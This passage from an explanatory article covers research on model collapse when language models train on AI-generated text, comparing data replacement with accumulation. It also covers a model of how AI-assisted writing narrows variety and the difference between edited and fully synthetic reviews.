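They also tried this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each passage, trained the next version on those continuations, and repeated the process. In their printed example, the prompt is about medieval church towers, but by the ninth generation the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell only slightly when each round included a random 10 per cent of the original text. The setup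 probably exaggerates the narrowing a bit, because the models searched for highly probable continuations, while chatbots usually choose words with some randomness.

### What changes if the old data stay

In these experiments, each generation's output replaced all or most of the earlier text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new text to the old. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The models got worse at predicting the original stories when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when the collections accumulated.

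Accumulation also gives each model more text, so the researchers ran a version in which the replacement collections grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original stories mattered. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those "original" stories, so no human text was involved.)

For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, they worked out the error exactly. Call the error after the first round c. If data are replaced, the error after n rounds is c × n. If they accumulate, it is

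c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When data accumulates, the newest batch in round i makes up 1/i of the total, so its noise adds c/i² to the squared error, where c is the amount each round adds when new data replaces the old. The total under accumulation never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. After 50 rounds, the error is 50c with replacement and 1.63c with accumulation. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result by proving that, in linear regression, replacement leads to collapse and accumulation avoids it, both with probability one.

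A model that avoids collapse can still get worse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that error under accumulation eventually rises every round, although it stays below a fixed limit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulation can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. In one experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, an image generator trained on accumulated pictures of faces still produced both men and women but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

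### Which assumption fits the web?

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which helps to explain why researchers disagree about whether it has happened. They argue that catastrophic failure is unlikely because old text remains available after a model is trained and developers filter what they use. They still expect models to lose some rare content, though they don't know how much or how fast. Several of them also worked on the accumulation study, so this isn't an independent assessment of it.

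Accumulation is also an imperfect description, because developers may train on only a selection of the accumulated text. The original human text then makes up less of each selection over time. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error still seems to level off, but nobody had proved this when they wrote.

The web also gains new human text, mixed with AI text that developers can't reliably identify. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this case for bell curves. Any fixed share of fresh real data, however small, lets the estimates eventually approach the truth. Even with no fresh data, accumulating data limits the expected loss of variance to 2 per cent when the first sample has 100 draws, compared with 39 per cent after 50 rounds of replacing it.

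"Eventually" can take a very long time, though. The table follows from their formula for the squared error of the estimated mean.

| Generated share of new data | Growth in total data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

About 35 per cent of new web pages contained AI text in mid-2025, which would be on the safe side of the threshold if language models behaved like bell curves. They are far more complicated, so the exact threshold shouldn't be taken too seriously. Still, detecting AI text seems much more useful when most new text is AI-generated.

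According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model with plenty of natural data can still collapse if it also learns from models that are collapsing. Having many developers with separate models may therefore not preserve variety, because the models may learn from one another.

### Users who settle for the default

All these results assume that new human data are as varied as the original data. This may not hold when people write with AI, because they may stop expressing some of their differences. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) built an economic model of this behavior in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*.

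Each user has a preferred version of a text, represented by a point on a line. For a hotel review, the line might run from gentle to harsh. Preferences follow a bell curve with variance σ², and the AI knows that curve exactly. The user sends a message about their preference, and more effort makes the message more precise. The AI then returns

output = w × message + (1 − w) × population average

where w = σ² ÷ (σ² + variance of the message's noise). A vague message gets little weight, so the output stays near the average. Users choose how precise to be by minimising

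expected squared gap between output and preference + λ × I

where I = −½ ln(1 − w) is the amount of information in the message and λ is the cost of providing it. They can also write the text alone at a fixed cost, which gives them exactly what they wanted.

The table works this out for σ² = 1 and λ = 1, assuming that everyone uses the AI.

| User's distance from the average | Weight on the message (w) | Average output |
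|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.56 |

Users within about 0.87 of the average, who make up 61 per cent of the population, accept the default instead of explaining their preferences. Texts change most for users just inside that limit, whose preferences are fairly distinctive but not enough to be worth explaining. The most unusual users write alone if they have that option.

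Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, the texts vary less than the preferences behind them, and that the variance falls further as explaining oneself takes more effort. This happens even when the AI is perfect and each user chooses sensibly. A larger training sample wouldn't help, because the cause isn't sampling error. The prediction fits Röttger and colleagues' study, in which writers usually kept the AI's paragraph unchanged.

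Next, they let each new AI learn from the texts that people produced with the previous one. The AI's estimate of what people want gets narrower, so unusual users need more effort to get the same result, and some of them give up. If there is a limit to how unusual preferences can be, everyone ends up with identical texts after a finite number of rounds. If preferences follow a bell curve, which has no such limit, this can't happen in a finite number of rounds. The researchers think the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run, but they haven't proved it.

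Several things would stop or slow this spiral:

- If explaining a preference gets cheaper fast enough, variety can recover completely. If the cost falls too slowly, all the texts may become identical before it is low enough to help.
- If people can still write alone at a bearable cost, variety never falls to zero. In simulations, it went in cycles, because unusual users left when the AI became too bland and came back once their own texts had improved it.
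- If very unusual preferences are common enough, the people who hold them keep the texts varied.
- Developers can add human text, especially from unusual people. In simulations that started from a variance of 1, making 1 per cent of the training data human text from the extremes sustained a variance of 0.57. Making half of it human text from around the average sustained only 0.05.

The spiral again depends on the assumption that new data replaces old. In the main version, each AI learns only from the latest round of texts. Keeping the old human texts should slow the narrowing, though they would make up a shrinking share of the data.

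Reviews also differ from the tasks in the model. A short review takes a minute to write without AI, which should help preserve variety. But a reviewer can choose to write nothing, an option the model leaves out. If a guest with an unusual complaint finds the chatbot's draft useless and gives up, the complaint never becomes training data.

### Edited experience and no experience

A guest's complaint polished with AI and an AI-generated review of a hotel the reviewer never visited are quite different as training material, and calling all AI text "synthetic" obscures this. Unlike a review generated from ratings, the complaint may contain a fact that no model had access to, such as which lift was broken.

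*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) supports this distinction for a single round of training. Mixing rephrased text with natural text caused no visible harm, while mixing in textbook-style text generated from scratch made the model worse at predicting other kinds of writing. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) likewise found that models got worse as the share of synthetic data rose, and that changing individual words in human text worked better. Its proof that such editing prevents collapse is less convincing. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof assumes the number of edits shrinks by a fixed proportion every round, but the number barely fell in the paper's own data.

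Many AI-assisted reviews fall in between. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of the Tripadvisor reviews were on average 77 words longer than the guests' drafts. The model had almost no other information about the stay, so the extra words must be mostly padding, restated ratings or guesses. A recommender or language model that learns from such text can't separate the guest's facts from the additions, and neither can an AI detector, because both are in the rewriting model's words.

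A platform with its own drafting tool could avoid the problem by saving what the customer typed or said. Readers would see the polished review, and the platform would train its systems on the original. This wouldn't help with reviews that people polish in a separate chatbot.
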